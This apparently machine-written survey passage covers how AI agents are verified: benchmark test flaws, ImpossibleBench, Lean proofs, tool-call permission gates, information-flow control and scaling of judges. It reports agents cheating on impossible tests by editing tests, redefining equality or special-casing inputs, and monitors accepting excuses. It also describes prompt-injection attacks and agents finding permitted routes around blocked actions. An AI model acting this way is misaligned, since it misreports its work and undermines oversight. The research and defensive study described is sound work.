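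The billing agent can still enter the wrong amount. A grammar can exclude a negative number or a thirteenth month, but it accepts "March, $40" whether or not the customer owes $40. A menu of three options is easier to control because a person can review each option beforehand, though the agent may still pick the wrong one for a particular case.

Forcing an output into a fixed format can also make its content worse. Suppose the grammar allows only "charge" or "refund", followed by an amount. Without this constraint, the model starts with "charge" 20% of the time and always adds an amount. It starts with "refund" the other 80% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it continues "nothing until the customer confirms", which the grammar forbids. Charges therefore make up 96% of the valid texts that the model would write freely. The decoder, however, removes a forbidden token only when the model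 reaches that point in the text. It allows "refund" 80% of the time and then forces an amount after it, so four in five outputs are refunds that the model would have issued less than 1% of the time if it wrote freely. The developer could instead let the model write freely and reject invalid outputs. This keeps the proportions right but throws away about four in five attempts.

### Good solutions that tests reject

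A test suite does check content. The best-documented fault in such suites is that they reject correct solutions, and much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model is given the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests, which come from the human programmers' fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed every candidate problem for such faults.

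Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test suite, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that nobody had asked for. One problem from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

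The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362 problems. This selection also made the audit poor at finding tests that accept wrong patches, because a problem whose tests pass almost any patch looks solved and never enters the sample.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%), while panels of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

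This second audit did count test suites that check too little and can therefore pass an incomplete fix. The AI-assisted review put 4.1% of all tasks in that category, and the engineers put 9.4%. A disagreement that large suggests that wrong acceptances are harder to recognise than wrong rejections. A wrong acceptance looks like a success, so it leaves no failure for someone to investigate.

A strong model can also pass a broken task. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks are both broken and passed. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little, and others from memory. In the February audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one problem, the model's written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. One of those details was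 a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

Overly strict tests do more harm when they supply the reward in training. A correct fix gets no reward if its function name differs from the one the tests expect, while code fitted to the tests gets full reward. Rejecting correct code therefore gives an agent a reason to look for incorrect code that the tests will accept.

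### Bad solutions that tests accept

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by making every honest solution fail. The team took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter ones from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, such as a count of 3 where the right count is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the right answer and adds a test that expects a different one for the same input. For the SWE-bench problems, the team dropped any altered test suite that the original human fix or an empty patch could pass.

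The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore broken these instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench problems when they could resubmit after a failure, and 33% when they could not. Resubmission also raised their pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83%.

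Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 defined a new kind of object that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

Restricting access to the tests reduced cheating, but the effect on legitimate performance depended on the restriction. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the conflicting problems fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored performance on the solvable problems. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. OpenAI's models used each of the main methods in more than 14% of their cheating on the conflicting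 problems, and read-only tests don't prevent an agent from writing code that special-cases the test inputs or redefines equality.

The team also let agents end a run by submitting a short message that flagged the task for a person. With this option, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on the original problems dropped slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench problems.

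Zhong and colleagues also had language models read the records of these runs and flag cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code spans many files. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but Claude Opus 4.1 kept it for "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the excuse.

These percentages come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But agents also cheat on tasks that are possible. The team read some of the runs that the monitors had flagged on the original benchmarks, and most of them contained cheating.

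### Specifying a sorting program

A proof can cover inputs that a test suite leaves out, but it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, even for a simple task like sorting a list.

Suppose the developer's specification requires only that each item in the output be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also meets it. A proof checker would correctly accept both programs.

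The developer can also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as often as before. For a list of numbers, these two conditions allow only one output. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output must be 1, 3, 3.

When invoices are sorted by date, those with the same date may appear in any order. Ten such invoices have about 3.6 million possible orders, enough to encode any six-digit number. A correctly sorted list could therefore carry confidential data, like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. Requiring invoices with the same date to keep their original order closes that channel.

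The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program could try every possible order until it finds one that is sorted. With 20 different items and a billion attempts per second, this could take 77 years. Many verification tools also require a proof that the program finishes, but that proof doesn't limit how long it takes. The specification also restricts only the returned list, so the program might copy the invoices to a public file. The developer has to rule that out separately, either with another condition or by using a language in which a sorting function cannot write files.

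### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. It treats each statement as a *type*, a precise description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A small program called the *kernel* applies a few fixed rules to confirm that the object has the right type. As in proof-carrying code, whoever writes the proof doesn't need to be trustworthy. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is short enough for experts to study closely, and others can write independent kernels to compare it with.

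A file can pass Lean's checks without fully proving the theorems it states. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which produces a warning but not an error, or declare new axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A program can easily catch both by having Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on and rejecting any theorem whose list includes a placeholder or an unfamiliar axiom.

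It is harder to notice that a statement means something other than its author intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that no charge takes a customer's credit below zero, and represents the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0. The theorem is then true of every billing program, including one that charges $3 to a customer with $2 of credit. The kernel is right to accept the proof, and a more capable prover would not help, because the error is in the statement being proved.

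The same fault can occur in Dafny, a language in which programmers attach conditions to code and a solver tries to prove that the code always meets them.

### Turning instructions into formal rules

People usually instruct agents in ordinary language, so someone or something has to translate their wishes into conditions. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model, as part of a system that judges the record of what an agent did. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total.

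FormalJudge breaks the request into small factual questions, such as the total cost and the two dates. Ordinary code reads the answers from structured data where it can, and a language model supplies the rest. The system then writes the conditions in Dafny, and a solver combines them. Here the budget condition holds (750 is at most 800) but the date condition fails, so the trip breaks the rules.

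The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three benchmarks, averaged over seven agents from the paper's results. Every method used Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model.

| What the judge must detect | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| Broken user requirements | 66.2 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Fabricated results | 65.4 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

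"Correct" here means agreement with a majority of three AI models that had each examined the record three times. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the methods with one another, but agreement with careful human judges could be higher or lower.

Zhou and colleagues credit much of the gain to formal proof, arguing that a proof covers all possible inputs while a Python script checks one case. That advantage is real for a sorting program but doubtful here. Once the system has extracted the facts, the solver only has to establish that 750 is at most 800 and that 15 March is before 16 March, and a correct Python script would give the same result. Splitting the request into small questions may explain more of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chose the wrong conditions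 or misread the record, and the solver still accepts a proof based on a false fact.

The method held up even when the judge was much weaker than the agent. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) detected fabrication by agents with 72 billion parameters with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, agents received the Dafny conditions and a list of their violations, then tried again. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the safety measure rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%. Part of these gains may come from agents fitting their behaviour to the written conditions, which is an improvement only to the extent that the conditions are right.

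### The 722 manuscripts

Proof checking has had a larger trial in mathematics, on the work of a very capable system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

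Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The kernel is good at catching wrong signs because it rejects steps that depend on them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but Infobae reports that he worries about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. The three withdrawals reflect only what readers found in a day, so they can't serve as an error rate for the collection.

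A different problem appeared in a proof that did have a Lean version. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalisation and verification took 17 more. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the written paper and the Lean files differ. Lemma 8.6 in the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves, so the kernel's acceptance of the code is no evidence for the lemma as written.

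The theorem may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The mismatch matters to a reader who wants to learn from the argument or reuse Lemma 8.6, because that reader needs the paper itself to be correct, and the Lean files do not establish that. A reader who needs only the result can ignore the paper, but still has to confirm that Lean's final statement, with the definitions it uses, expresses the Navier–Stokes problem. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and they don't grow when a stronger model produces a longer proof.

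It is easiest to check that a formal statement matches its intended meaning when the meaning is public and settled. Mathematicians have known the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, so many people can tell whether a Lean version is faithful. Infobae reports that other questions in the October release were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer a question from *Scientific American* about this. If a model chooses the question, writes the formal statement and finds the proof, the kernel still guarantees that the proof establishes the statement, but nobody has an independent version of the question to compare the statement with. Most software is in a similar position. A billing program has no statement that experts have debated for years, and its specification would have to cover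 contracts, taxes, refunds and months of different lengths.

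## Tests of permission checks on tool calls

A developer who can't write a full specification for a billing program can still check each action the agent takes along the way, such as deleting a file or sending a message. A rule about a single tool call is much easier to write than a full specification, but it can miss harm that depends on what the tool actually does or what the agent did earlier.

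### One call through the gate

Suppose the billing agent wants to remove old test invoices, so it proposes to delete the folder `billing/tmp` and everything inside it. The model can't delete anything itself. It writes a request that names a tool, `fs.delete`, and supplies a path and a setting that includes subfolders. An ordinary program, the *gate*, receives the request and decides what happens next. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, describe such a gate, and under their example rules the check would go roughly like this:

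1. The gate finds the rules that cover `fs.delete` and reads the arguments. The path must start with the workspace folder and must not contain `../`, which would lead out of it. This path passes.
2. The gate compares the agent's earlier calls with its budget, which can cap calls, retries and cost.
3. Another rule sends any deletion that includes subfolders to a person. The gate logs this decision with its reason and waits for an answer.
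4. If the person agrees, the gate runs the call, removes anything that looks like a secret key from the result, and logs the outcome. If the person refuses, the agent gets an error.

Under other rules, the gate could have allowed the call immediately, blocked it, or altered it before running it. When the gate blocks a call, it returns a reason and a hint, such as "use a path inside the workspace", so the agent can correct a simple mistake.

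### Why the gate sits outside the model

A developer could instead list the permitted tools in the model's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on three models, using an explicit list and a direct ban on all other tools, but the models did not reliably comply. When a separate program removed forbidden tools from the set offered to the models, use of those tools fell to zero. This result comes from the design rather than the models' behaviour, so it should hold for other models, as long as nobody tampers with the tool registry or the credentials that identify the agent.

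A permission check that runs outside the model also keeps working after an attacker has taken over the model. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. These instructions can change which tool calls the agent proposes, but not the rules the check applies to them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning used a similar arrangement before language-model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places a program called a *shield* between a learning agent and its environment. The shield stops any action that would break a formal rule about what may happen and in what order. It depends on the rule and a simplified model of the environment, not on how the agent learns, so developers can change the agent without rebuilding the shield. In most of the experiments, the shield also improved learning.

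The main drawback of shielding is that it needs a simplified model of the environment that shows when each action is unsafe. Few tools exist for building shields, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies only one that handles environments involving chance. A usable model of a company's email, files and bank accounts would be far harder to write than a model of a small game, which helps explain why tool gates mostly rely on rules about calls.

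### What a rule can mention

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for agents and sorts rule-breaking calls by the information the gate needs to catch them. The gate can detect a missing or malformed argument from the call alone. It needs the current state of the booking to refuse to cancel a flight that has already left, and a record of earlier calls to enforce a rule that the agent must look the flight up first. It may also need to check whether the customer's approval has expired.

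A fixed allow-list contains only tool names, so it cannot restrict how an agent uses them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The list must include the tool that sends money, and the agent can then send any sum to anyone.

Rules that check a tool's arguments are tighter than rules that check only its name. *Progent* (2025) can restrict arguments to particular values, such as approved recipients. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against undefended agents and 1.0% of the time when a language model wrote the rules, and the agents did about as much useful work. Filtering by tool name did worse on both measures because it had to block a tool completely or allow every use of it. *Progent* also reports that hand-written rules can reduce attack success to zero.

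Rules that fix the allowed arguments in advance can't handle the refund example, since nobody knows the right account until the agent has read the transactions. Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, lets a rule refer to earlier calls and their results. The agent must first list last week's transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. A language model writes this rule before the task starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't influence it. The exception is a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", where the model has to read the list to extend the rule, so anyone who can edit the list can change what the agent may do.

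Sapien's rules can contain ordinary Python code, so they can express almost any condition. For the same reason, no program can determine in every case what a rule will allow, much as no program can always tell whether an access right will leak.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses existing permissions instead of rules written for each task. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into *scopes*, bundles of permissions that a user can grant to an outside app. MiniScope takes the scopes from public documentation, counts the functions each one unlocks, and picks the combination that covers the agent's plan with the lowest total. For example, it would pick two scopes that unlock two functions each over a single scope that unlocks 30. It then asks the user to grant any scopes that are missing. Once a scope is granted, MiniScope doesn't check the arguments of tool calls,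 so an agent that may send email can send any email to anyone.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the things an agent can reach instead of to its tools. A permission might let the agent read June 2026 in a calendar, for example. If the agent asks for June and July, AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs, and refuses the call because July is left over. The same permission applies when the agent opens the calendar in a browser, where AC4A covers up any text or buttons outside it. Without this browser check, an agent that lacked access to the calendar's programming interface might use the web page instead.

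Someone has to match every function and page element to a resource, and Sharma and Grossman consider this AC4A's main practical weakness. Unmatched page elements stay visible, the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Some rules also fit the scheme badly. For example, to allow only purchases under $200, a developer would have to define those purchases as a separate resource.

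The designs so far assume that each tool works as documented. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. Their example is a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics over the network, an effect missing from its description. They analyse a tool's code before it runs and list its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network.

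The analysis can't determine which file a future call will write to, so on its own it would have to block every write whenever some paths are forbidden. Adam and colleagues therefore have tool developers wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path during the call. The analysis also confirms that every effect is wrapped. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and it can't analyze what happens inside external systems such as databases and web services.

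### Results from live agents and from replays

Only some of the tests used a live agent that could respond to a refusal. Others replayed recorded calls or used invented requests, so the figures cannot be compared directly. Of the two benchmarks in the table, AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking accounts, and Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications with more than 600 tools.

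| Design | Test | Unwanted actions prevented | Useful tasks lost | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-aware rules (Tiffany and colleagues) | Live agents on AgentDojo; analysis of 949 attacks | 93–95% | 1–5 of 97 | Language model |
| Allow-list (same study) | Same | 83–87% | 0–2 of 97 | Language model |
| Order-aware rules (same study) | Live agents on Toolathlon; analysis of 212 attacks | 65% | Success rate within 4% of that without rules | Language model |
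| Argument rules, budgets and approvals (Sigdel and Baral) | 225 simulated replays, no live model | 68% | Success fell from 36% to 7% | Researchers |
| Analysis of effects with small sandboxes (Adam and colleagues) | Replays of 3 scenarios, each in a good and a bad version | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Assumed to exist already |
| Grouped permissions (Zhu and colleagues) | About 2,600 synthetic requests for 10 real apps | Not measured | Not measured | Services' documentation, with user approval |
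| Resource permissions (Sharma and Grossman) | 2 case studies | No rate | No rate | App developers or third parties |

The attack figures for Sapien come from analysis, and the task figures from live runs. In an ordinary test, researchers plant an injection and see whether the agent follows it, so a good result may come from the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. They also assumed that any language model Sapien consulted about a call would wrongly approve it. Under these assumptions, the 93–95% measures only the protection that the rules provide.

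Sapien did much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there used tools that the task required. One attack aimed to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary the user had asked for. A rule can confine the agent to that summary file, but it can't easily check whether the summary is true. Allow-lists did worse still, blocking about half as many of these attacks as Sapien did.

Useful tasks failed when the model that wrote the rules guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One rule required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Tighter rules didn't always make more tasks fail, though. The model that wrote the allow-lists sometimes withheld a sensitive tool altogether, while Sapien could permit it for one narrow purpose. On Toolathlon, more tasks failed overall with the allow-lists than with Sapien.

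Sigdel and Baral's replays show a much steeper trade-off. They changed 20% of eligible calls into unsafe or invalid ones and, in some runs, added faults such as timeouts. Checks on argument types and tool names prevented none of the injected violations. The type checks' failure is odd, because the injected errors included wrongly typed arguments. Adding argument constraints and budgets prevented 59.7% of the violations. Adding approvals and a filter for secrets raised this to 68.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

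The fall in task success probably overstates how much the rules would hinder a live agent. The strictest rules blocked only 6.7% of harmless calls, and a live agent could have read the hint and tried again, which is impossible in a recorded trace. The replays may also overstate safety, because a live agent could have responded to a refusal with a different harmful call. The filter for secrets caught 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its detections was real.

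Adam and colleagues' perfect score shows that their mechanism can work when someone supplies the right policy, but six replayed sessions can't show how often it would work. The comparison with existing protection is still informative because a sandbox around the whole tool server, with one fixed policy, stopped only one of the three bad versions and blocked one of the good ones.

MiniScope tests how small a set of permissions can be. When Zhu and colleagues asked commercial language models from 2025 to choose the permission scopes, the models found the smallest sufficient set only 70–83% of the time. The researchers also found six connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 were enough. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user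 for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits, but a simulation can't show how carefully real people answer permission prompts.

### Permitted calls that combine into a leak

Permitted calls can combine into a leak, as in the earlier example of the billing agent publishing customer records. An agent that may read a private salary file and send messages can leak the salaries in two calls, by reading the file and posting its contents to a company-wide channel. Adam and colleagues saw a similar case with Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked to set up a project, the agent copied a settings file that contained a private key. When asked to publish the project, it uploaded the key with everything else.

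A developer trying to list the dangerous combinations of 20 tools could review all 190 pairs in an afternoon. But there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, before counting the different arguments each call can take.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a design that gives each job role a maximum set of permissions, uses a classifier to narrow that set for each task, and bans certain combinations of permissions. The design uses 15 permissions, which make 105 possible pairs. Noyan has so far produced 600 synthetic requests labelled with the permissions they need, but has not tested how well the design works.

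Banning a pair of actions also blocks harmless uses. A ban on combining private file access with sending messages would stop the salary leak, but it would also stop the agent from reading the user's notes and telling a colleague when to meet. The harm depends on whether the message contains something from the file that its recipient shouldn't see.

### Following the data

A *data-flow label* records who may read a piece of data and stays attached as the data moves. Suppose only Ana and Ben may read the salary file. Once the agent has read it, the gate gives the same label to everything the agent writes, because the gate can't trace which words came from the file. The agent may then message Ben, but not a channel that includes Carl. If the agent also reads a document meant for Ben and Carl, its later messages may go only to Ben, the one person who may read both sources.

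*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines this label with another that records whether data comes from a trusted source. An agent that has read an email from a stranger then can't take a consequential action, such as sending money, because the email may have influenced the choice. Both ideas are much older than AI agents, and *SPA* (2026) traces them to the Bell–LaPadula and Biba models of computer security.

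These rules soon become too strict, since reading one confidential or untrusted item can block most of the agent's later actions. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding such items from the model that plans the work. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails, the planning model receives only a placeholder and passes it to the messaging tool, which receives the actual text. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the emails and puts its answer behind another placeholder. CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates the planner from untrusted data this way, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

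With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, while some attacks worked when the researchers turned the checks off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. When neither had checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because it hid the data.

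*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) more recently compared CaMeL with its own system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement, so the test couldn't show what the rules contribute. The separation from untrusted data may have been enough to stop the attacks, or the models may have learned to ignore attacks like these.

Labels follow data that the agent copies or rewrites, but they don't fully cover what its choices reveal. For example, the agent could open one public web page if a private file mentions redundancies and a different page if it doesn't. This is a form of Lampson's confinement problem. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES can prevent direct flows of data. Blocking indirect flows as well would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. Their guarantee also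 leaves out signals such as the timing of calls.

Small permitted answers about hidden data can also add up. FIDES can let the planning model see a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit, but 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

Someone also has to supply the labels. *APPA* (2026) lets developers label their tools gradually and treats missing labels conservatively, so any call that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. It also logs past calls, so a rule can require that some event has or hasn't already happened. These features don't help if a label is wrong, for example if someone has marked the salary file as public. Correct labels also don't show whether a message is true. Because Ben may read the salary file, the gate would let the agent send him a false summary of it.

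### Agents that look for another way

Most of these tests involve an outside attacker or a faulty call, and rules designed for those cases may do little to stop an agent that is itself trying to achieve a blocked result. For example, the trust label in FIDES blocks actions that untrusted text may have influenced, but if the agent has read only trusted material, any action it chooses passes that check. FIDES's labels on confidential data would still apply.

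Even in tests with an outside attacker, a gate can get a perfect score while permitted actions still cause harm. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into gates and tested them on AgentDojo with two models. On the banking tasks, the gates reduced attack success rates from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero. But some injected payments were diverted to already known payees and still went through, and the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. In nine workspace tests with one of the models, the agent also carried out deletions ordered by the attacker. This is displacement, although the pressure came from an attacker rather than from training.

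Tiffany and colleagues came closest to testing a search for permitted routes. When simpler checks didn't settle whether an attack was possible, they gave the rules and the attacker's goal to another agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had it look for a way to reach the goal within the rules. People judged the cases it couldn't solve. On Toolathlon, Sapien's rules left a route open for about 75 of the 212 attacks. A stronger searcher might find routes that both the agent and the human judges missed. The researchers also chose the goals themselves, rather than testing goals an agent would adopt because a refusal blocked its work.

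To test that, researchers could give an agent an ordinary task that needs one blocked action, with no attacker present, and see whether it stops, asks for permission or finds another way. For instance, the billing agent might not be allowed to open the payroll database but be allowed to edit and run tests that connect to it. The form of the refusal could affect the result. When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the source code of the failed condition so that the agent can correct itself, but an agent could also use that code to find a way around the rule.

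## Comparisons across levels of capability

A rule that stops one agent may fail against a stronger one that finds another route. Researchers can measure this by keeping a check fixed while varying the agent's capability, or by strengthening both together. Most comparisons so far test reward functions or language models acting as judges, so they apply only indirectly to permission rules on tool calls.

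### A fixed reward and a stronger agent

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the video game *River Raid*. They wrote nine imperfect proxy rewards and, for each one, made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the network grew, and in four of those five the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

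One of these abrupt changes occurred in the traffic example described earlier. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, and only agents with networks above a certain size stopped cars on the ramp to raise the average speed. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

Other cases depend more on what counts as a loss. Larger networks gave the simulated diabetes patient more insulin and reduced the medical risk. Pan and colleagues recorded this as a fall in true reward because they defined it by the cost of treatment. A designer who cared more about health than cost would call it an improvement.

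Their test most similar to narrowing an action space varied how finely the traffic agent could control its cars. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount, so coarser rounding left the agent fewer actions. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about level while the true reward fell. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen no reason to keep the coarser controls.

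The kind of capability matters too. In *River Raid*, one proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. With this proxy, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

In most cases these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even where the agent hacked them, so they were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Given one bad agent and one acceptable one, the detectors would pick out the bad one between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the detector and the task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. This fits the later argument by Laidlaw and colleagues that small differences in action probabilities can add up to very different outcomes.

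### A fixed judge and stronger answers

With language models, one judge can assess the work of many different agents. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged samples of all the models' answers without seeing the answer key. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong when measuring how many errors a judge caught.

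The judges missed more errors when the answers came from stronger models. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared blind spots may explain part of the drop, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly all their judges.

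Stronger models make fewer errors, so a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily let more errors through. Suppose the weak model is wrong 60% of the time and the strong one 20%, and the judge has the catch rates above.

| Share of all answers | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong and rejected | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong and accepted | 19% | 17% |

The strong model makes a third as many errors as the weaker one, but almost as many get past the judge. Anyone who relied on the number of errors caught would greatly overestimate the improvement.

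A similar pattern appears in harder work by some of the strongest models of 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which required a proof. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch when they acted as judges. However, Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

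### Stronger judges

A developer with a stronger agent can usually get a stronger judge as well. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and in the other two subjects it hardly rose. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model.

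One reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time.

In *Hard2Verify*, weak judges mostly failed by approving almost everything. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones. Longer reasoning helped some judges considerably. It raised OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a 100-point score that combines both rates. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller version of the model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has to work through a proof in order, so one careful reading helps more than several quick ones.

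In both studies, the wrong answers were failed attempts to solve the problems, and nobody had trained the models to get wrong answers past these judges. Wong and colleagues showed that such training can teach a model to exploit a judge's errors, so these catch rates may overstate how often a checker would catch wrong answers from an agent trained against it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

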